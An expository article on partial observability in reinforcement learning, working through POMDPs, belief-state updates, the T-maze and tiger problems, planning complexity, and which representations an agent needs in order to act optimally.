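# Partial observability and sufficient state representations: when an agent's observations are enough to act on, and when they mislead

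## When is what an agent sees enough?

Partial observability means that an agent must choose its actions without seeing the whole state of its world. An agent is anything that receives information step by step and acts on it, such as a robot arm, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that operates a website. The robot arm receives camera images, which do not show the weight of a cup or what is behind it. The language model receives a screenshot or part of a page's text, but not the rest of the page or the database underneath. Sometimes the missing information does not affect which action is best. Sometimes the agent can fill it in from memory, and sometimes nothing the agent has ever received is enough to determine it. Researchers use the theory of partial observability to distinguish these cases and to work out what an agent must remember to act well.

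*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building, a useful example for defining the basic terms. The state s describes the world and, together with the action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. For the robot, the state is roughly the floor, the hallway intersection and the direction it faces. An action a is a move or a turn. The observation o is what the robot's sensors report at one step, perhaps "wall ahead, opening on the left", which fits many places in the building. The reward r is a number the designer assigns to each step, say 1 for reaching the mail room and 0 otherwise. The history h is everything the robot has observed and done so far.

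A policy is a rule that maps the information an agent has (a state, an observation, or a history) to an action or to probabilities of actions. The usual score for comparing policies is the value function, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that V is also the expected total reward if the run has a probability 1 − γ of ending after each step, which is 2% when γ = 0.98. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

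### The Markov property

The word "state" carries a technical demand, the Markov property: given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. As an equation,

Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀).

The left side predicts from the present alone, and the right side from the present plus the whole past. If the two always agree, the past is redundant. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) write the same equation for an arbitrary representation z, which may be a state, a raw observation, or an observation with some memory. This form is useful because the property belongs to a chosen description, not to the world itself.

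*MDPs and (PO)MDPs* (Wu, 2022) uses the example of the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going. If the ball is at position 5, it could be at 4 or 6 in the next frame. Seeing the previous frame would tell us which, so the current position xₜ alone does not have the Markov property. Two consecutive frames are enough when the ball is in free and steady flight. For example, if it was at 4 and is now at 5, it will be at 6. In general, xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, so the pair (xₜ, xₜ₋₁) has the Markov property.

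When the next step depends on something from the previous step, Wu's general recipe is to add that information to the state as an extra variable. Taken to its limit, this makes the entire history the state, with hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁). The history always passes the test because it contains its own past, but it grows without end, so it is hard to learn from or compute with.

Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, concludes that any properly modelled sequential decision problem is Markovian. The claim is partly true by definition, since on this view a model that fails the test was not proper, but it is a useful corrective to talk of "non-Markovian worlds", which nearly always means that a description leaves something out. The hard part is knowing what is missing. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly give them the last four frames, and Tao, Guo and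 colleagues (2025) observe in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* that the field usually assumes this amounts to full observability. Four frames are enough to work out velocities, but they don't show anything that left the screen before the first of them.

### MDPs and POMDPs

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a decision problem in which the agent sees a state with the Markov property. Its ingredients are a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in s′ after taking a in s, a reward function R(s, a), and the discount factor. Actions may have uncertain effects; the agent is never uncertain about where it currently stands. This buys a great simplification. The best achievable value V* satisfies

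V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ],

known as the Bellman equation. The future enters through V*(s′) alone, with no mention of how the agent came to be in s′, and only the Markov property licenses that. It follows that some optimal policy looks at the current state and nothing else. In an MDP, memory is worthless.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has all the components of a Markov decision process, but the agent can't observe the state directly. It adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The underlying process still has the Markov property, but the agent's observations generally do not, so its policy has to use the history or a summary of it, such as the belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state. Kaelbling and colleagues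 stress that the model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information about it. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time and gains knowledge through the same action.

The POMDP is older than its use in AI. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the case of finitely many hidden states as a problem in control theory. Operations researchers took up the model in the following decade, with industrial examples. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) works through the maintenance of a machine whose internal condition the operator can judge only from its output. AI researchers took up the model in the 1990s. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*,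 presented it to them as a formal basis for planning problems they already cared about, but complained that the existing algorithms were very inefficient. Cassandra later reported, in *A Survey of POMDP Applications*, that most of the recent research interest came from AI.

How much the hidden state matters depends on what the observation conceals. At one extreme it conceals nothing, because each observation can come from only one state. A thousand different camera images may all show the same arrangement of blocks, and the agent can still identify the arrangement from any of them as long as no image fits two arrangements. Allen and colleagues call such a problem a block MDP and remark that examples are rare.

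An observation may also hide part of the state that doesn't affect what the agent should do. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a simulated robot arm to imitate an expert that grasps and places objects. Each object has one of up to 512 masses. The mass affects how the arm moves, and therefore what happens next, but never which action the expert chooses. Li and colleagues calculate that the imitator needs to remember zero bits about the mass during the grasp (one bit is enough to tell two possibilities apart). With 512 possible masses, the trained policies' memory carried about 0.03 bits about the mass during the grasp, and across all the settings the arm succeeded in 91 to 99 per cent of attempts. If the expert squeezed heavier objects harder, the imitator would need to remember the mass.

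An observation can also leave out something the right action depends on. The office robot sees identical T-junctions on the fourth and seventh floors, but it should turn left at one and right at the other. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent that chooses each action from its latest observation alone must do the same thing in every place that looks the same, and they call this "hardly a promising approach".

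Two situations are aliased when they look alike to the agent but call for different actions or have different futures. The 512 masses are aliased whenever the arm's current view doesn't distinguish them, and so are the two junctions. Aliasing hurts the agent's performance only at the junctions, because they call for different actions.

### The T-maze

A small maze contains all of this. Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced it in 2001 to test whether a learning agent could carry a piece of information across a long gap, in a task that was otherwise easy. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and walks N steps to a T-shaped junction, where it must turn up or down. A goal lies in one of the two arms, chosen by a coin toss before each episode. The agent cannot see it from the junction. What it can see, on the start square and nowhere else, is a sign.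 In the version of Allen and colleagues the sign is the colour of the square: blue means that the goal is up, red that it is down. Every corridor square looks the same, and the junction looks the same whichever arm holds the goal. Let the right turn earn a reward of 1 and the wrong turn nothing, with the episode ending either way. (Bakker paid 4 for the right turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, and charged 0.1 for standing still.)

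A state here is a position together with the side the goal is on. With N = 10 there are eleven squares from start to junction, and therefore 22 states, but the agent has only four observations: blue, red, corridor and junction. On the start square, the observation identifies the state completely. In the corridor, the agent can't tell its position or the goal's side from the observation, but it doesn't need either for the current step, because the right action in all 18 corridor states is to walk on. At the junction, the agent still can't see which side the goal is on, and the right action depends on it.

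Take an agent without memory. At the junction its policy has one free number, the probability p of turning up. Half the episodes have the goal up and half have it down, so it finds the goal with probability

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that a memoryless agent can often improve its lot by acting at random in ambiguous places, because randomness gets it out of loops. Here it gains nothing. The agent collects the reward half the time, and no amount of training will raise that.

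With one bit of memory, the agent can always make the correct turn. Let m be a bit that the agent sets to 1 when it sees blue and to 0 when it sees red, and otherwise leaves unchanged. At the junction, the agent turns up if m = 1 and down if m = 0. Its value from the start square rises from ½γᴺ to γᴺ, which is the best any agent could do, even one with a map and a view of the goal.

The observation and the bit together still do not make up a state. An agent in the corridor with m = 1 doesn't know whether the next square is more corridor or the junction, but it could tell from a count of its past steps, so the pair (o, m) fails the Markov equation. This failure is harmless, and Allen and colleagues make the general point that an agent need not resolve the underlying state to behave optimally, but must retain enough information for the best policy to become clear.

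A window of recent observations, which worked for the moving ball, would have to be much longer here. To reach back to the colour, it would have to hold eleven observations at N = 10 and seventy-one at N = 70, the longest corridor Bakker tried. The task requires little memory, but learning to use that memory is still hard. Of the three learners Bakker compared, the worst was a lookup table with exactly one memory bit that it could switch on and off. An LSTM, a recurrent neural network with special cells for holding information over long stretches, learned the task in all ten runs for corridors of up to 50 steps. Bakker's explanation is that the table had no way to trace a success at the junction back to the moment when it should have stored the colour.

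The figure of one half depends on details of the layout. If the corridor were two squares wide, an agent could walk on the left after blue and on the right after red, and its position at the end would tell it which cue it had seen. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a T-maze variant designed to prevent this: the player cannot act on the cue for a set number of steps, and the game then moves it to the middle of the maze. Li and colleagues check for the same trick in their robot arm, which can store a fact in its pose. An agent can also act in ways that keep the evidence in view. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a three-dimensional game, meant as a test of memory, in which the colour of a column tells the agent which objects to collect. In preliminary runs, agents with no memory learned to move so that the column never left their sight, even in a room full of walls.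 Whether an observation is enough therefore depends partly on the policy that produces the observations.

Researchers still use the maze. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects many mazes in a row, with a new cue at the start of each corridor that replaces the previous one. One bit of memory is still enough, but the agent has to learn to overwrite it.

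Memory is enough to solve the T-maze because the agent saw the missing fact earlier. In other tasks, the agent often never sees the missing fact, so memory can't supply it. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with the game Battleship, where a player fires at squares of a grid to sink ships it cannot see. In the version with the least information, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. A richer version shows a grid of all hits and misses so far, which is as much as perfect memory could provide. That grid has the Markov property, since older observations would add nothing to it. An agent that also saw the ships would do better than any memory allows, so its score is an upper bound that a player who can't see them usually cannot reach.

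### Missing, misread and noisy

An agent in the T-maze can turn the wrong way even when its observations contain the information it needs. Suppose it stands on a blue start square and its vision system classifies the square as red. This is misperception. To tell it from missing information, imagine a perfect reader given exactly the same observations. It would get the colour right, but if it were placed at the junction with no memory of the start square, it could only guess. Missing information alone limits the agent to choosing correctly half the time, whereas an agent that consistently mistakes blue for red and red for blue, and acts on what it sees, always turns the wrong way and earns nothing.

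Noise limits even an agent that reads and remembers perfectly. If the start square shows the wrong colour at random one time in ten, such an agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it can wait on the square, and the errors are independent from step to step, it can take the majority of three looks and raise that to about 97 per cent. Repeated looks help against noise because the errors differ from one look to the next. They do little against misperception, where the same picture tends to produce the same mistake, so the agent has to get better at reading the picture.

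Whether an error counts as noise or misperception depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a corridor sometimes looks like a corner to a robot. If a sensor module outputs "corner", the error is noise, which the POMDP represents in its observation function. If the agent receives the raw image and interprets it, the same error is a misperception. The second description is the natural one for an agent that takes in pixels or page text directly.

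Noise can also leave the information an agent needs intact. Bakker ran a second T-maze experiment in which two of the three numbers in each corridor observation were random. Both neural networks learned about as well as before, because the noise did not affect the sign or the junction.

A poor score alone does not show whether an agent lacked information or failed for another reason. Tao and colleagues looked at a popular family of tests in which simulated walking bodies receive only their positions or only their velocities. More often than not, an agent with the full set of readings scored lower than a recurrent network with partial readings. This suggests that something other than a lack of information, such as the type of network, was holding the fully informed agents back. They therefore propose to call a task "memory improvable" only if giving the agent more of the state, with everything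 else held roughly equal, raises its score. Some standard tests leave little room for such improvement. For example, agents with no memory already do well on versions of pole balancing with random noise added to the readings.

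## How does a belief stand in for the hidden state?

One bit of memory is enough in the T-maze, but in most problems nobody knows in advance which parts of the history will matter later. A general solution is to keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each hidden state s. If the agent's model of the world is correct, the agent can replace the history with the belief without losing any information useful for choosing actions. In the T-maze, the belief holds more than the task needs because it also tracks how far along the corridor the agent has come.

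### Updating a belief

The agent calculates its new belief b′ from the old belief b, the action a it has just taken and the observation o that followed. The calculation rests on Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of some evidence given a cause into the probability of the cause given the evidence:

Pr(s′ | o, a, b) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) · Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b).

Take the factor Pr(s′ | a, b) first. It is the probability of landing in s′ before the agent has looked, and the agent gets it by adding up all the states it might have come from. This is the prediction step:

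b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

The factor Pr(o | s′, a, b) simplifies, because once the new state and the action are given, the old belief has no bearing on what the sensors report. What remains is the observation function O(s′, a, o). Multiplying by it is the correction step:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | b, a).

The denominator is the sum of O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) over all s′, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

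Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the agent west, but the agent stays put if a wall blocks it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be on squares 1, 2 and 4, and it moves east. Prediction gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent does not see the goal, so correction sets the third probability to zero and scales up the others, giving 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, although neither observation could distinguish between the three identical squares.

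An agent has to update its belief using its actions as well as its observations. Baisero points out in the lecture *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)* that an action may change a part of the state that no observation shows, so an agent that remembers only what it saw can lose track of the state.

With finitely many states, the update is exact and takes little compute. For continuous states, Baisero lists the standard substitutes. A Kalman filter, which stores only a mean and a spread, is exact if the world is linear and the noise follows a bell curve. A particle filter approximates any other belief with a set of sample states. A mean and a spread are sometimes not enough. For example, the office robot may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, but the mean would place it between those floors, where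 it probably is not.

### An MDP over beliefs

A belief has the Markov property. To plan, an agent needs the expected reward of each action and the probabilities of its next beliefs. The expected reward is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). The next belief is a fixed function of b, a and o, so its probabilities follow from those of the next observation, Pr(o | b, a), which the correction step already computes. Both quantities depend on the history only through b, so two agents with the same belief face the same prospects even if their pasts differ.

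It follows that any POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs. The Bellman equation carries over:

V*(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V*(b′) ],

where b′ is the belief that results from b, a and o. Beliefs are also easier to learn from than whole histories. Baisero notes that an agent practically never meets the same long history twice and can't easily tell which histories call for similar actions, whereas similar beliefs usually do.

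The belief must cover everything that affects the future. Hauskrecht (2000) notes in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that a belief about the present state is not enough when observations arrive late or actions take effect late. For example, an agent also needs to keep track of any command it has sent that has not yet taken effect. The usual fix is to include pending commands and observations in the state.

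### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate planning over beliefs with a small problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and reports the tiger's side correctly 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again and continues.

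There are two hidden states, so one number describes the belief. Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. If the agent hears the tiger on the left,

b = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If it listens again and hears the same,

b = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.970.

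Hearing the tiger on the other side would have cancelled the first report and returned the belief to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100.

| Lead for "left" | Belief b | Expected reward of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
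| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

An agent with one step left should open a door only if the expected reward beats the −1 it gets for listening, which requires a belief above 0.9 for one side. With two steps left, the optimal policy never opens a door, because the pair would be reshuffled and the agent could then do no better than listen on its last step. It does better to listen now and decide on the last step. With four or more steps left, the optimal policy opens a door for some beliefs.

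For the game that continues indefinitely, with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the optimal rule is to listen until the lead is two, then open the other door. Waiting for a lead of three would make the agent surer, and would be better if the game ended with the first door. It takes 4.2 listens on average and leaves a net reward of 5.2, compared with 2.7 listens and a net reward of 4.0 for a lead of two. But a new round begins after each door, so the extra listening delays the next reward. Per step, a lead of two earns about 1.08 and a lead of three about 0.98.

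### Acting to find out

Listening earns no reward and doesn't move the tiger, so it is useful only for the belief it produces. The belief MDP accounts for this without a curiosity bonus, because V*(b′) is higher for beliefs that allow a good choice, and the Bellman equation subtracts the penalty of 1 for listening from that gain.

A simpler agent that finds the most probable state and takes the best action for that state misses the gain from listening. If the tiger were certainly on the left, the best action would be to open the right-hand door, and vice versa, so this agent never listens. It opens a door at every step, always with a belief of 0.5, and loses 45 each time on average. Kaelbling and colleagues make the general point that an agent must take its degree of uncertainty into account, since the right thing to do when lost may be to read a map.

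A subtler shortcut, known as QMDP, keeps the whole belief but plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step. Sutton and Barto, in the lecture slides *Partial Observability*, give its formula:

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a),

where Q_MDP(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and then acting optimally with the state in full view. They remark that the method cannot produce policies that act to gain information, though it works surprisingly well in many cases.

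The tiger problem is one of those cases, but adding a single action to it makes QMDP fail. An agent that could see the tiger would earn 10 at every step after its first action, whatever that action was. QMDP therefore assigns every action the same future value and compares only immediate rewards: −1 for listening and 110b − 100 for opening the right-hand door. It listens when b is 0.5 or 0.85 and opens the door when b is 0.970, just as the optimal policy does. But it listens only because listening has the best immediate reward. If the agent could also wait, with zero reward and no new information, QMDP would wait for ever and earn zero, while an agent that listened would still earn 1.08 a step.

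Looking one observation ahead does not fix this. If a planner considers a single hearing followed by a final decision, its belief after the hearing is 0.85, and opening a door would still lose 6.5 on average. The hearing would not change its decision, so listening would seem wasteful. Listening raises the expected reward only in plans that contain two hearings.

Useful information is often further away than this. In a navigation task that Baisero calls the Heaven/Hell problem, the agent knows its own position but not which of two exits is the good one. It can ask a priest, who stands in the other direction. An agent that knew the answer would leave by the good exit, so the detour isn't worth taking in either hidden state, and a planner that reasons state by state will never take it. The best policy is to walk back, ask, remember the answer and then leave, which Baisero describes as easy to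 execute and "deviously hard to discover". In Hauskrecht's main example, which has the same structure but higher stakes, a physician who is unsure of the disease can wait, order tests, or operate. Tests cost money and take time, during which the patient may get worse, and their value depends on whether the result could change the treatment.

### The shape of the value function

Even with two doors, there are infinitely many beliefs, so a planner cannot go through them one by one. It can still solve the finite-horizon case because the optimal value has a simple shape.

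With t steps left, a complete plan is a policy tree: a first action, then a branch for each possible observation, each with its own next action, and so on. Fix one such tree p. In each hidden state s it has some expected value V_p(s), and an agent with belief b expects to get

V_p(b) = Σₛ b(s) V_p(s).

This is a weighted average, so as a function of b it is a straight line (a plane when there are three states). The agent may choose whichever tree is best for its belief, which gives

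V_t(b) = maxₚ Σₛ b(s) V_p(s).

There are finitely many trees, each with its own straight line, so the highest line at each value of b traces a curve of straight pieces that can bend only upwards. Such a curve is called "piecewise linear and convex". The tiger problem with one step left has three trees, one for each action, and their lines are 110b − 100, 10 − 110b and −1. The curve starts at +10 when b = 0, falls to −1 at b = 0.1, stays flat until b = 0.9 and rises back to +10 at b = 1.

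Free information cannot lower the expected value, because value is a convex function of belief. From b = 0.5, a hearing moves the belief to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability, so the average belief is still 0.5. On a curve that bends upwards, the average height at the two outer points is never below the height in the middle. Information may still fail to raise the expected value. A single hearing gained nothing for an agent with one decision left because 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85 all lie on the flat stretch of the curve.

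A planner can build the value curve for t steps from the curve for t − 1, and needs to store only the lines that form it. For an infinite horizon, the optimal value function is still convex, but Kaelbling and colleagues warn that it may have infinitely many pieces. A long enough finite horizon can approximate that function as closely as needed.

### The cost of exact planning

The number of trees is a problem because it grows so quickly with the number of steps. In the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, there are 3 trees for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most of them are useless. Only five of the 27 two-step trees are best for at least one belief, and a planner can discard the rest before going on. Hauskrecht cautions that the number of lines can still grow exponentially in a single round, and that identifying which ones to discard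 is intractable in general.

According to *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026), an ordinary MDP can be solved in about K⁴ operations when the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are each at most K. Researchers don't expect a similarly fast algorithm for POMDPs. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the partially observed problem over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which means it is in the class PSPACE and at least as hard as every other problem in it. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes all NP problems, whose solutions can be checked quickly.

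The problem becomes easier, though still NP-complete, when the agent receives no observations. A blind agent's plan is a single list of actions, and checking how well a given list does is quick. Observations make the plan branch, and the full tree may be too large to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computing beforehand, an agent probably cannot follow an optimal policy with only modest time and memory at each step.

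The hardness proof turns a logical formula of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ …" into a POMDP in which some policy earns at least 0 on average exactly when the formula is true. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) adds that when a formula with p variables is false, every policy's average is below 0 by at least (1/2)^(p/2). Estimating the best achievable average to within that margin would still reveal whether the formula is true, so allowing a small error does not remove the difficulty. But the margin is only about one millionth for 40 variables, so this argument applies only to very precise approximations.

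Planning over an infinite horizon is even harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy does better than a given threshold. The result covers both discounted and undiscounted rewards, but it matters much less with discounting. If no reward exceeds 100 in size and γ = 0.95, everything after the first 194 steps is worth less than 0.1 in total, so a planner can solve the 194-step problem and ignore the rest. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this kind of truncation for a broader class of models. If the best policy's value exceeds the threshold, a program that tries longer and longer horizons will eventually confirm it. The program may run forever if the value exactly equals the threshold, but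 few designers would care whether the value equals the threshold or is slightly above it.

These are worst-case results, and the tiger problem is much easier than the worst case. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the structure of its optimal policy stopped changing once the horizon reached 56 steps. But their exact algorithm became impractical at around 15 states and 15 observations, so for an office-corridor problem with 89 states they used an approximation and got what they considered a very good solution.

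### Beliefs from a wrong model

Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief MDP seems to reward an agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent computes its belief from a correct model, so when it assigns 97 per cent to a state, the world is in that state 97 per cent of the time. This answer becomes weaker as the model becomes less accurate.

Later observations can often correct a wrong starting belief. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) reviews the conditions under which this happens, a property called filter stability. The starting belief must not rule out anything possible. It also helps if the influence of earlier states fades quickly, or if the sensor responds differently to different states, as it does when the agent listens for the tiger. Suppose the tiger is on the left and the agent initially gives that only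 a 10 per cent chance. Its belief rises to 0.39, 0.78 and 0.95 as "left" reports outnumber "right" reports by one, two and three. A starting belief of exactly zero would stay at zero, because each update multiplies the old probability.

More listening does not repair a wrong sensor model in the same way. Let the true accuracy of listening be 65 per cent, while the agent still assumes 85. It stops at a lead of two, as before, and its belief is 0.970. The true probability is

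0.65² / (0.65² + 0.35²) = 0.4225 / 0.545 ≈ 0.775.

The agent expects to gain 6.7 from opening the door, but it loses 14.7 on average. Including the listening steps, it loses about 3.9 per step, so it would do better to listen forever and never open a door, which loses only 1 per step. Kaelbling and colleagues solved this version using the correct accuracy. The optimal policy is then to listen until the lead reaches five, when the belief is 0.957 and matches the true probability.

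The model can also be wrong even when its accuracy figure is right, because the update treats each hearing as independent evidence. Suppose an echo causes the errors and is either present or absent for the whole round. Each hearing is still correct 85 per cent of the time, but all the hearings in a round agree. The agent is 97 per cent sure after two hearings and would be 99.98 per cent sure after five, yet it is right only 85 per cent of the time, because the later hearings repeat the first. Adding the echo to the hidden state corrects this. The belief then stays at 0.85 however long the agent listens, and the best policy is never to open a door.

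## What is the least an agent must remember?

A belief computed from a correct model keeps everything that could matter to a decision, and usually much that could not. Adding a clock to the wall of the T-maze shows how much an agent can discard. The clock has twelve readings, starts at a random one in each episode and advances by one at every step. The agent can see it from every square, but it has nothing to do with the goal. A belief over the full state must still track the clock, because the clock is part of that state. With ten steps to the junction, there are 11 squares, 2 possible sides for the goal and 12 clock readings, which makes 264 states, but the agent only needs to remember one bit, the goal's side, to turn the correct way.

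A representation z is sufficient for control when the best policy that uses it does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history:

max V over policies π(a | z) = max V over policies π(a | h).

The left side can never exceed the right, since a policy that uses only z is also a policy on the history that ignores the rest. The definition is hard to apply directly because a designer would first have to solve the problem with the full history, which is the work a summary is meant to avoid. Conditions that a designer can check one step at a time would help.

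### The information state

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, give two such conditions. Take any rule that compresses each history h into a value z. Then z is an information state if, for every history and every action,

E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a] (reward condition)

Pr(z′ | h, a) = Pr(z′ | z, a) (self-prediction condition).

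The reward condition means that z predicts the next reward as well as the whole history does. The self-prediction condition means the same for the next value of z. Neither equation includes a hidden state. Subramanian and colleagues treat the world as a system that takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards, so the conditions make sense even for an agent that knows nothing about the system's inner workings.

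In the T-maze, the pair (colour of the start square, number of squares walked) passes both tests without including the clock. For every action, it determines the reward and the pair's next value. The pair (colour, whether the agent is at the junction) fails one of them. It determines the rewards, but when the agent is in the corridor, the pair's next value depends on how far the agent has walked, which the pair does not record.

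The reason that planning on an information state loses nothing is a short argument that runs backwards from the end. Suppose the run lasts T steps. Let Vₜ(h) be the best expected sum of rewards from step t onward given the full history, and let V̄ₜ(z) be the same quantity for a planner that works with z alone. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so both are zero and they agree. Now suppose they agree at step t + 1. The value of taking action a at step t, given the history, is

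Qₜ(h, a) = E[r | h, a] + γ E[Vₜ₊₁(h′) | h, a].

By assumption, V̄ₜ₊₁(z′) can stand in for Vₜ₊₁(h′). The reward condition then allows z to replace h in the first term. The self-prediction condition allows the same in the second term, because all that remains inside the expectation is a function of z′. The result is

Qₜ(h, a) = E[r | z, a] + γ E[V̄ₜ₊₁(z′) | z, a] = Q̄ₜ(z, a).

The two planners therefore assign the same value to every action, so they have the same best actions and the same Vₜ. Since agreement at step t + 1 implies agreement at step t, the planners agree at every step back to the first. If γ is below 1, the result also holds for infinite runs, because the contribution of rewards after step T shrinks in proportion to γᵀ.

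The whole history and the belief are both information states, though the whole history is a useless one. But a representation can be sufficient for acting well without meeting the conditions for an information state. If the T is replaced with a straight corridor that has the goal at its far end, walking on is the best action everywhere. A constant representation is then sufficient for control, because the agent needs neither memory nor observations. It satisfies the self-prediction condition trivially, a degenerate case that Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) warn about in *Bridging State and History Representations*. But it fails the reward condition, because walking earns 1 on the last step and 0 before that, while the representation is the same at every step.

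### Four levels of forgetting

Representations range from the full history to the constant, merging more and more situations along the way. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call representation A finer than representation B if B merges every pair of situations that A merges. In the T-maze with a clock, the four levels that matter most are as follows.

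| Level | What the coarsest version keeps | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| Observation-predictive | colour, position, clock reading | 264 |
| Self-predictive | colour, position | 22 |
| Q*-sufficient | position, and the colour at the junction only | 12 |
| π*-sufficient | the best action: walk on, turn up or turn down | 3 |

An observation-predictive representation forecasts the reward and the next observation, and the agent can update it from its old value, the action and the new observation. Ni and colleagues identify this level with the belief. It has to keep the clock reading, since the next observation includes the next reading. (If the clock showed a fresh random time at every step, even this level could drop it, because no past reading would help with the forecast.)

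An information state is also called a self-predictive representation. It drops the clock because neither the reward nor the rest of z depends on it. Subramanian and colleagues give a general version of this case, in which the state has two independent parts and only one affects the reward. They connect it to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that tries to predict everything it sees can use all its capacity on a screen of changing pictures irrelevant to its task.

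A Q*-sufficient representation merges two histories only if every action has the same optimal value in both. With γ = 0.98, walking on is worth 0.82 on the start square and 0.98 on the last square before the junction, so the representation must keep the agent's position. The colour does not change these values, because an agent that then acts optimally will turn the correct way after either colour. Histories that differ only in colour therefore merge everywhere except at the junction.

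A π*-sufficient representation merges histories that have the same optimal action, even if that action's value differs between them, so it retains only which action to take next.

Ni and colleagues proved that each of the first three levels in the table implies the next, for histories as well as for fully visible states, and that the reverse does not always hold. The step to π*-sufficiency follows without a theorem, because if every action has the same value in two situations, the same action is best in both.

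The small numbers at the bottom of the table apply only to an agent that stores its whole history and rereads it at each step. The label at the junction depends on the colour, but the label in the corridor no longer contains it. An agent that keeps only z, and updates it as observations arrive, cannot recover the colour once z has lost it. This agent needs four values: walk on after blue, walk on after red, turn up, turn down. It therefore carries one bit in the corridor instead of none, which matches the single remembered bit plus a look at the current square. Ni and colleagues note that recurrent networks update their memory step by step, while Transformers read the whole sequence at once. The self-prediction condition is enough to rule out this kind of forgetting, because z on the last corridor square must predict whether its next value will contain blue or red, and so must already contain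 the colour.

### Being able to express a policy and being able to learn it

Three labels are enough to act on, so it may seem wasteful to keep more. The trouble starts when the agent has to learn which action goes with which label. Q-learning, the standard method, keeps an estimate Q(z, a) for every pair of representation and action, and after each step moves it a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

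Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) − Q(z, a) ].

The target contains the estimated value of the next z, z′. If z′ lumps together situations with very different values, that estimate is an average over them and can be misleading.

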